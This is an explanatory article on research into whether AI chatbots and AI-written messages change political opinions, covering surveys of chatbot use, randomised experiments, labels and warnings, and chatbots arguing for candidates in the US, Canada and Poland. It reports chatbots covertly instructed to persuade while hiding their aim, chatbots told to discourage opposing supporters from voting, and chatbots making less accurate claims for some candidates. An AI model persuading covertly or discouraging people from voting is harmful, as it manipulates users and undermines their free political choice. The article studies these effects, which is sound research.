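# Whether AI-generated political content changes what people believe, and whether one model answers the same question differently each time

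## How a change of political opinion is measured

AI-generated political content is writing or conversation about candidates, parties and policies that an AI system produces. Campaigns can use AI to produce leaflets, posts or call scripts in bulk, and voters can get such content by asking a chatbot what a tax proposal would do or where two candidates differ. Researchers study it mainly through randomised experiments, in which they test its effect on people who read it or talk with a chatbot, and audits, in which they ask a chatbot planned questions and score the answers.

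These methods help answer two questions. The first is whether AI-generated content changes what people believe about politics, and by how much. The second is whether a model gives the same political answer when someone asks again or when someone else asks. The second question matters to the first because no two people have quite the same conversation with a chatbot, whereas everyone who sees a television advertisement sees the same one. Any measured effect of a chatbot is therefore an average over many different texts.

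A language model is an AI system that produces text piece by piece. It has learned from a very large body of writing how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far. At every step the software picks one piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer when asked again. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the most widely used in the United States. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

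### How many people ask chatbots about elections

On a September evening in 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through the midterm ballot race by race with ChatGPT, looking for the candidates who best fitted Johnson's values. Johnson is one of several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Estimates of how common such voters are depend a good deal on the question pollsters ask.

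The low estimate of how many US adults ask AI chatbots for election information is 8%, from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, shortly before the November vote. The high estimate, 40%, comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares the two figures and attributes the gap to how the question is asked.

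Other surveys make that explanation plausible. Pew's question was about people who "are using" chatbots for one election. A broader question produced a much higher figure. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that when the polling firm asked 1,000 adults in April 2026 about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, 56% answered "never", so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. The figure also depends on how often someone must use a chatbot to count as a user. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center asked how often people get news from chatbots, and 2% answered often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The share of users is therefore 25% if "rarely" counts as use and 9% if it does not. Asking about intentions gives another number. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll of registered voters in which 15% thought they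 were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

A percentage also depends on which group it is a share of. Pew's 8% of adults are the same people as 15% of chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots. NPR reported that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew report NPR was citing, gives 42% as the share of all adults and 86% as the share of users. Pollsters also disagree on how many adults use chatbots daily for any purpose. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found 11%, while Gottfried and colleagues found about a quarter.

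All of these questions can miss people who never use a chatbot but still read text written by a language model. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across one at least sometimes. In the caucusai poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody knows how many of those searches bring up a summary.

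For persuasion in a particular campaign, Pew's 8% is probably the better guide to how many people deliberately consult a chatbot about the election, and it is a minimum for how many encounter AI-written text about it. Most of these chatbot users want facts. FingerLakes1.com (2026), in an article on the Pew survey, reports that 76% of them looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of adults, but the estimate is rough because only 427 respondents were in the election-information group, where the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points. Among adults under 50, 11% use chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Records of actual use are consistent with the survey, with political questions making up 5 to 18% of queries in the datasets that Bode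 and Groome describe in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026).

### The experiment, step by step

Surveys of use cannot show whether a chatbot changed anybody's mind. Someone who consults ChatGPT about a Senate race and then votes Democratic may have already planned to vote that way. Comparing chatbot users with everyone else does not solve the problem, because the users are younger, and younger people differ politically from older ones for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A researcher could correct for age, education, and interest in politics, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain the result.

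The standard experiment gets round this as follows:

1. Participants rate an attitude, meaning how far they agree with a policy or favour a candidate, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each of them at random either to the treatment, such as a persuasive message or conversation, or to a comparison task.
3. They read the message, hold the conversation or do the comparison task.
4. They rate the attitude again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

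Random assignment works because it gives every participant the same chance of landing in either group, regardless of age, partisanship, interest in politics or how easily they are persuaded. With enough participants, the groups therefore resemble each other in every respect, including the ones nobody measured. Some differences will remain by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large these are likely to be, which they cannot do for the differences between people who chose ChatGPT and people who did not.

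*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used this design in one part of a larger study. Participants answered three questions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Some, picked at random, then talked with a chatbot that openly argued against their position, while others chatted about their impressions of autumn. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

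The experiment depends on the chat about autumn because people's ratings can change between one asking and the next for many reasons, such as thinking about the topic for the first time, clicking carelessly or seeing something in the news. The comparison group is exposed to all of these, and also talks with a chatbot, but doesn't get the argument. The autumn chat does not remove the effect of politeness, because only the participants who have just sat through ten minutes of argument for a basic income can guess what the researcher hopes to see.

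The meaning of the result also depends on what the comparison group reads. If that group reads nothing political, the difference between the groups is the effect of the AI's message. If it reads a message by a human campaigner, the difference shows how much more or less persuasive the AI's message was than the human's, and it can be zero even if both messages changed their readers' opinions a lot.

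### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Half of them then talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and half talk about something else. The averages (invented for the purpose) come out like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Comparison group | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Difference between groups | 0 | 8 | 8 |

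The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 49 − 41 = 8 points. Both groups started at 40, so subtracting the comparison group's change from the treated group's, 9 − 1, gives the same answer. A researcher with only the treated group would report a shift of 9 points, which includes the 1 point that group would presumably have gained without hearing any argument, as the comparison group did.

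The first rating makes the estimate more precise, though it isn't essential, because random assignment already makes the groups alike on average. Suppose the standard deviation, the usual spread of answers around the average, is 25 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 8 points is about 3.1 if the researcher looks only at the second ratings. Most of that uncertainty comes from people having held very different views to begin with. If the first and second ratings are closely correlated, at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the margin to about 1.9. To get the same gain by recruiting, the researcher would need nearly three times as many participants.

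The SD also serves as a unit for comparing effects measured on different scales, such as 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale and half a point on a five-point scale. Dividing each effect by the SD of the answers on its own scale makes them roughly comparable, and here 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person now supports the policy more strongly than about 63% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. However, the result also depends on how much opinions vary. Among people who broadly agree, the SD might be only 16, and the same 8 points would count as 0.5 SD even though the chatbot had not moved opinions any further.

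### Why 8 points is not 8% of the vote

An 8-point effect is a change in the average rating, and it does not show how many voters changed sides. Suppose 60 people out of 100 rate the policy at 21 and the other 40 rate it at 71. Their average is 41 and their SD is about 25, as in the example. If everyone who rates the policy above 50 would vote for it, it has 40 votes.

If a chatbot raises everyone's score by 8 points, the opponents go from 21 to 29 and the supporters from 71 to 79. The average rises to 49, but no votes change. If the chatbot instead moves 16 of the opponents from 21 to 71 and leaves the other 84 people unchanged, the average is also 49, but the policy now has 56 votes and wins. An average effect of 8 points can leave the vote unchanged or shift it by 16 percentage points, depending on who moved and how close they were to switching sides.

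In the basic income experiment, the size of the change looks very different depending on the unit. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on the five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues then treated the question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot, and support shifted by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot had argued. They counted neutral answers as votes against, so a move of one step on the scale, from "neutral" to mild agreement, changed a participant's vote. The result of a real ballot would differ further because people forget, hear from the other side, vote on other issues, or stay at home.

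In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to read or discuss something and then report their views. Nearly everyone in the treated group gets the message, but most people outside the survey never would. If 8% of adults had the conversation in the worked example and it moved them by 8 points on average, opinion in the whole adult population would move by 0.64 points. If 40% had it, opinion would move by 3.2 points. These figures are too high, because they count every request for election information as a persuasive conversation. In field experiments, people see messages or use a product in something close to ordinary life, so the results already account for those who never get the message.

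### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Whether 8 points is a lot depends on how much campaigns persuade people without AI, which political scientists have found is very little. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the basic income experiment, and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), 40 from earlier research and nine of their own. In these experiments, real campaigns and organisations contacted randomly chosen voters through canvassing, phone calls, mail or advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election was zero.

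The researchers found exceptions. Contact long before election day could persuade people when the effect was measured immediately afterwards, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding the voters who would mind. Persuasion was also more feasible in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This last exception makes the findings less useful as a comparison for AI experiments, many of which concern policies on which people have no settled view. Opinions on those policies should be easier to change than a vote for president.

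Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck measured the effects of political advertising in conditions much closer to those of the typical AI study. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context...* (2020), they ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing 49 advertisements to about 34,000 people and asking for their views right afterward. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It also moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were about equally small for attack and promotional advertisements, for Democrats and Republicans, and in contested and safe states, so the low average does not seem to hide a group of voters on whom advertising works well. On a 0 to 100 scale, the change in candidate ratings is a little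 over 1 point. A chatbot that moved people by 8 points on that scale would have had more than six times the effect of the average presidential advertisement, at least in the first minutes after the conversation.

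## Political messages written by AI, with and without a label

The simplest exposure to AI-generated political content is a text that someone reads once, such as a leaflet or a post. Researchers first compared such texts with human-written ones, and later asked whether it matters if readers know who wrote them.

### The first comparisons with human writers

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest tests, compared real propaganda with articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers collected six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with each article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement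 with the main claims, one of which was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's versions.

A few weak articles account for much of that 3.9-point gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles omitted the claim they were supposed to make, and without them agreement was 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. With better prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best articles using the same survey answers that they then averaged. Propagandists have since adopted the technology. *Generative propaganda*, a study of the state-backed website DC Weekly, found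 that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

Few Americans probably had firm views on Saudi funding for the wall. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested messages about familiar policies on 4,829 Americans in late 2022 and found much smaller effects. Readers of an AI-written message rated a public smoking ban 3.6 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale, and an assault weapons ban 1.8 points higher, than people who read a neutral text, such as one on the history of skiing. For four other policies, including a carbon tax, the average effect was 3.2 points. Messages by ordinary people raised support for the smoking and weapons bans by 3.4 and 2.4 points, so the model was about as persuasive as they were. It might have been less persuasive than professional campaigners.

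Both experiments used models that are now very old, though this may matter less than expected for static messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages written by 24 models of very different sizes on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do both, a larger one can do little to make a single page of argument more persuasive, though it has more opportunity to do so in a conversation.

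### What a label changes

In the weapons-ban experiment, 94% of people who read an AI-written message thought a human had written it. Lawmakers have responded to such confusion by proposing labels. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy AI-generated content to say so, but two American bills from 2023 with similar rules did not pass.

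*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether a label weakens a political message. Its 1,601 American participants each read an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms for what users post. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, then randomly varied only the description of the author. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that a policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. According to the 2025 preprint, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers recruited participants on 1 and 2 July 2024.

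Participants' views moved an average of 9.74 points towards the message's position on a 0 to 100 scale. Among those shown a label, 94.6% of the people told that AI wrote the message believed it, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it. But the labels made no significant difference to how far people moved. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

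Given the intervals, the AI label could still have removed up to 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or a little under a fifth, compared with no label, which is how most human writing would appear under a labelling law. It is very unlikely to have removed half. The 9.74 figure is less certain because the experiment had no control group that read an unrelated text, and it cannot be compared directly with the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues measured. The lack of a control group does not affect the comparison between labels.

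There are some signs that messages persuade less when labeled as written by AI than when labeled as written by a human expert. Older participants moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a person. Among participants who believed their label, the overall gap between AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. This second result is hard to interpret because the researchers dropped 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

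The label was also flattering, since it called the model an expert. The issues were ones on which few people have firm opinions, and the sample was 49% Democrats and 20% Republicans, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and a better sample. They showed 3,861 randomly sampled adults in Britain a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more. Their support for the policy was 0.02 points lower, also on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

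A label can lower people's opinion of a text without changing how the text affects their opinion of a policy, which helps explain some apparently contradictory research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Participants were rating the arguments, and a reader can call an argument weak and still agree with it a little more after reading it.

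In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling posts that contained AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. The likely reason is that a photograph is evidence only if somebody was there to take it. Learning who wrote an argument, such as one for paying college athletes, doesn't change how good the argument is.

### Warnings about bias and motives

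Researchers have had more success with warnings about what an AI might be trying to do. They tested these warnings in conversations with chatbots, so the results may not apply to leaflets.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, argued against that belief for three rounds. Before the conversation, one group read a light warning that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Another group read a heavy warning, which added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely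 to dislike. Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4.

| What participants read first | Average change in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | −1.20 | |
| Light warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | −0.86 | 28% |

The heavy warning removed 0.34 of the 1.20 points, or 28%. The confidence intervals for the two reductions, 9 to 35% and 16 to 40%, overlap so much that Altman's photograph may have had no additional effect. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the heavy warning.

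These percentages may be too low. Participants qualified for the conversation by agreeing at least moderately with a mistaken belief, and people selected for high scores tend to score a bit lower the next time. If that explains part of the 1.20, the chatbot persuaded people less than it seems, and the warning removed a larger share of the chatbot's effect.

Participants who got the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. The warning did some harm, because this chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs and the warned participants kept more of them. They also trusted chatbots in general slightly less afterward.

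A warning can reduce AI persuasion without mentioning parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings of a few sentences, which explained that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots then argued with participants about housing or one of 15 other political questions. The warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8 to 59.5%) and did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. Also disclosing which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

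"Roughly half" is less certain than that interval suggests, because the figure depends on how the reduction is calculated. The warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and unwarned participants moved by an average of 8.42 points, which makes the reduction about a quarter. Orchinik and Rand got roughly half by calculating a percentage for each topic and type of warning, then averaging those percentages with more weight on the more precise ones.

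### Why a warning works where a label fails

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label and a warning on the same chatbot. This ruled out the possibility that labels fail and warnings succeed because researchers tried labels mostly on static texts and warnings on chatbots. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to promote it. Without any disclosure, they moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, they moved 13.1 points. When a card also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, they moved 6.3 points.

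The label gave participants almost no new information, because at least 98% of them in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. They had not known that it was trying to persuade them. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI made no difference in this study, and EU law has required chatbot providers to make that disclosure to users since 2 August 2026.

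Static texts need another explanation, because the AI label made no difference in the study by Gallegos and colleagues even though 39% of readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message. People may not see an AI author as a reason for suspicion. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to arguments against their own position when they thought an AI had written them. Participants assumed that an AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone. A label leaves those assumptions in place or even prompts them, whereas a warning about bias or motives contradicts them.

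The notice that failed to reduce persuasion fits this account. DiGiuseppe and Robison told a further group that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts and that users should treat them as helpful tools. That group was persuaded about as much as people who saw no notice. The notice described AI systems as imperfect, whereas the warning in Orchinik and Rand raised the possibility of manipulation. The comparison is suggestive at best because these were different experiments with different chatbots.

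In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that "Sponsored" tags and an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products did not seem to be enough to make people recognise that it was persuading them. Shoppers may have noticed which products had a sponsor without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments. Teaching people about AI may also make them resist persuasion that has an ethical purpose. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute lesson in how language models work, using scenarios outside politics, and found that it reduced persuasion whether the AI's purpose was ethical or not.

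### Disapproval of campaigns that use AI

Voters can also object to a campaign's use of AI before reading its message. Earlier in 2026, for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the researchers who ran the British chatbot experiment asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. They then described a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to use either a human or a chatbot to talk to voters, either to inform or to persuade them.

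On seven-point scales, people rated using a chatbot less acceptable than using a human campaigner, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also rated the organisation behind the chatbot about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. When the aim to persuade was open, people showed similar disapproval and felt much more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to think for themselves. But they were no less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human, perhaps because they were not keen on either.

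Nobody in this study received a political message, so it measures disapproval of the sender and cannot show whether people would resist the argument. Someone can think that campaigns should not use chatbots and still find a chatbot's case for rent control convincing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both disapproval and persuasion after real conversations. The AI label did not make people think worse of the campaign, but everyone in that experiment had talked to a chatbot, so there was no human campaigner to prefer. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, but they still moved 6.3 points towards its position.

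## Chatbots arguing for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

Most of the experiments described so far concerned policies on which few people have firm views. A presidential election is a harder test, because voters have usually heard a great deal about the candidates and many have made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates during the 2024 US campaign, then repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025).

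### Harris against Trump

The participants were 2,306 Americans from two online survey panels (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents), who took part between 22 August and 5 September 2024. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump), rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100, and said how they would vote if the election were that day. A random half then chose the personal trait that mattered most to them in deciding whom to support, while the rest chose the policy issue that mattered most. All of them wrote a few lines about their choice.

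A computer assigned 1,174 participants to a chatbot arguing for Harris and 1,132 to one arguing for Trump. The chatbot used GPT-4o, searched the web when needed, and received each participant's ratings and written answers. Its system prompt (the operator's instructions, which users normally do not see) told it to be positive, respectful and fact-based. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the same questions again.

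Afterwards, people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). No group had a conversation about something else, so this figure combines the effects of both chatbots. If those effects were equal, each chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points, not much more than the average presidential advertisement did in 2016. In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, Lin and colleagues concede that the American effect was "not that much larger" than that of traditional advertisements.

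The pro-Harris chatbot probably had a somewhat larger effect than the pro-Trump one. Among people whose starting rating was one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, the gap between the chatbots was about 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 among people equally far to the Harris side. Most supporters of either candidate started at or very near their end of the scale and could hardly move further, so most of each gap must come from the opposing chatbot. The share of participants intending to vote for Harris also rose more after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot (2.1 percentage points) than the share intending to vote for Trump did after one with the pro-Trump chatbot (1.4 points). Neither increase differed significantly between the two candidates' supporters, some of whom had not been planning to vote.

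Lin and colleagues sorted all the participants into 1,259 Harris supporters and 1,047 Trump supporters. Anyone who was undecided is counted in one of those groups, so there is no separate result for undecided voters.

The gap between the chatbots also depended on the topic. It was about 3.8 points for conversations about a policy and about 1.9 points for those about a trait such as integrity or competence.

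### Larger effects in other votes

In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Before the Canadian federal election, chatbots argued for either the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. Before the Polish presidential election, they argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The researchers had also run a smaller experiment in the week before the 2024 US election, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs.

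| Vote | Participants in the comparison | Gap between opposing chatbots, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without a strong view | 193 | 22.7 |

The 10-point gaps again combine two movements. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney or 5.2 points towards Poilievre, depending on the chatbot, and in Poland they moved about 5.2 points towards either candidate. On a separate measure, voting intentions, the chatbots in these two countries won over roughly 10% of the people who had not initially supported their candidate, according to the researchers' reply to a referee.

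The psychedelics experiment comes closest to showing what happens to undecided voters, because the 193 people in the table started between 20 and 80 on the scale. It also had a proper comparison group for people with strong views, whose members talked with a chatbot about why cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable to the measure than opponents who had discussed cats, and strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable. The 14.8-point figure is rough (interval 6.0 to 23.7) because there were only 99 strong opponents.

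Lin and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak American result. Americans already knew a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts added little. The United States effectively has a two-party contest, whereas Canadians and Poles had more parties to choose from. Finally, the researchers also told the American chatbots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. A chatbot may not do both tasks well if it has to praise Trump to a Harris supporter while arguing that voting is pointless. The researchers dropped this instruction in Canada and Poland.

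The conversations about traits explain only a little of the difference, because the gap for American policy conversations was still only 3.8 points, compared with 10. Prior knowledge seems the most plausible of the three explanations, since it also fits the large effect on a ballot measure that few people had thought about. But no experiment varied how much participants knew, and the countries differ in many other ways.

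### Removing the facts

The researchers listed 27 persuasion strategies and had two language models score how much the chatbots used each one. The chatbots were mostly polite, adapted their arguments to the participant and relied on facts and evidence. In the American conversations, these strategies were associated with more persuasion, but stirring up anger was not. Because the researchers had requested a respectful and factual approach in the system prompt, two referees wondered whether the chatbots were just following instructions. In Poland, the researchers therefore gave some chatbots a goal but no advice on how to reach it. These chatbots used much the same strategies as the others, except that they told fewer stories, and were about as persuasive.

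A strategy can correlate with persuasion without causing it, because a chatbot may behave differently with people who are already changing their minds. To test whether two strategies caused persuasion, Lin and colleagues randomly barred some chatbots from using them. Barring personalisation in Poland reduced the gap between the opposing chatbots by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Barring facts cut the gap from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

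However, the instructions for this second test banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any "reason-based persuasion strategies" as well as facts, and one referee called them "extremely lobotomizing". One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The results show that a chatbot needs some kind of argument to persuade well, but they cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning built on them. The next section covers a larger British study that examines the number of facts more directly.

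### Less accurate claims for candidates on the right

In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims. An AI model from Perplexity, an AI search company, checked the chatbots' statements against the web and scored them for accuracy from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. With the standard instructions, the difference was about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada.

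The American gap does not seem to be specific to GPT-4o. When the researchers had 12 other models write a first reply to 400 of the participants, the pro-Trump replies were again much less accurate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the paper, suggest in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the models contain more information about some subjects than others. They warn, in a passage quoted by Nature Asia (2025), that this can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to stay truthful.

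A Perplexity model fact-checked the chatbots' statements, so its ratings needed checking too. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.62 with each other. A balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with the model's verdicts on all 80 chatbot statements it reviewed, though seeing the model's reasons may have made people more likely to agree.

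Another problem is that the checker penalised one-sidedness as well as error, so "less accurate" means some mixture of false and slanted. It gave 25 to the claim that Harris supports Medicare for All, which is a factual mistake because she had dropped that policy. But it gave 0 to a passage praising her transparency, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased", and 20 to one about Trump's education policy, partly for leaving out the criticism.

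Inaccuracy did not make the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers found no association between accuracy and persuasion, and the pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, the less persuasive of the two. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### What was left after six weeks

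The researchers surveyed the American participants again between 4 October and 2 November 2024, on average 41 days after the conversation. They estimate that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained (interval 23 to 44%).

Only 1,936 people, or 84%, came back. If the conversation had no lasting effect on those who dropped out, 34% is too high for the whole group. Lin and colleagues therefore recalculated the share assuming that everyone missing had gone back to their original rating, and got 25%. Dropouts would bias the result more if one chatbot had put off more people than the other, but that does not seem to have happened, as 84.3% of the pro-Harris group and 83.6% of the pro-Trump group returned.

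The method behind the 34% is a bigger worry. The researchers looked at whether the people whose ratings changed most right after the conversation also had the most different ratings six weeks later, rather than comparing the two groups at follow-up. Suppose a Trump supporter whose settled rating is 80 carelessly clicks 74 the first time, then 80 after the conversation and 80 again in October. This person appears to have moved 6 points and kept the whole change, although the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but that does not fully solve the problem, and the simulations they use to defend the method assume that first ratings contain no such slips.

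Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since careless clicks are equally common in both. About three quarters of a point, or 26% of the original gap, remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that this test is too weak to detect an effect that has shrunk so much, and in their simulations it missed a lasting effect more than half the time. The results for voting intentions at follow-up were also unclear. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely than the other group to intend to vote for Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no longer a difference in intentions to vote for Trump. About a quarter of the effect may have lasted six weeks, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

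### Were participants just being polite?

All of these results rely on what participants reported, and some may have moved the slider a few points out of courtesy to the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Using two opposing chatbots does not cancel this out, because polite participants would move toward whichever candidate their chatbot supported, widening the gap between the two groups.

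The researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. They revealed the attempt to persuade only in the debriefing, but participants could probably tell from the first message which side the chatbot was on. Nature Asia describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which does not match what the researchers told them.

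The turnout figures are some of the best evidence against the objection that participants were just trying to please. The American chatbots tried to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting, for example by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. Participants who were eager to please should have reported being less likely to vote. But Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 0.4 points after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters' rose by 0.2 after talking with the pro-Harris one. Neither change was significant, even though most participants started near 100 and had plenty of room to go down. The evidence is not conclusive, because people also like to be seen as good citizens who vote, and that may have offset any wish to agree with the chatbot.

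The chatbots without facts provide another check. Their aim was just as obvious, so courtesy should have moved people about as far as it did with the ordinary chatbots. If so, courtesy accounts for at most the 4.2 points that remained without facts in Canada and the 2.2 in Poland, and most of the effect in those countries was real persuasion. The American result is less certain because the entire gap was 2.9 points, and courtesy on the Canadian scale could produce all of it. The turnout figures are the main reason to doubt that it did.

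At the follow-up six weeks later, the remaining difference between the groups was too small and uncertain to show that the original difference reflected sincere answers. A clearer difference could have shown this, since few people would still be trying to please a chatbot by then.

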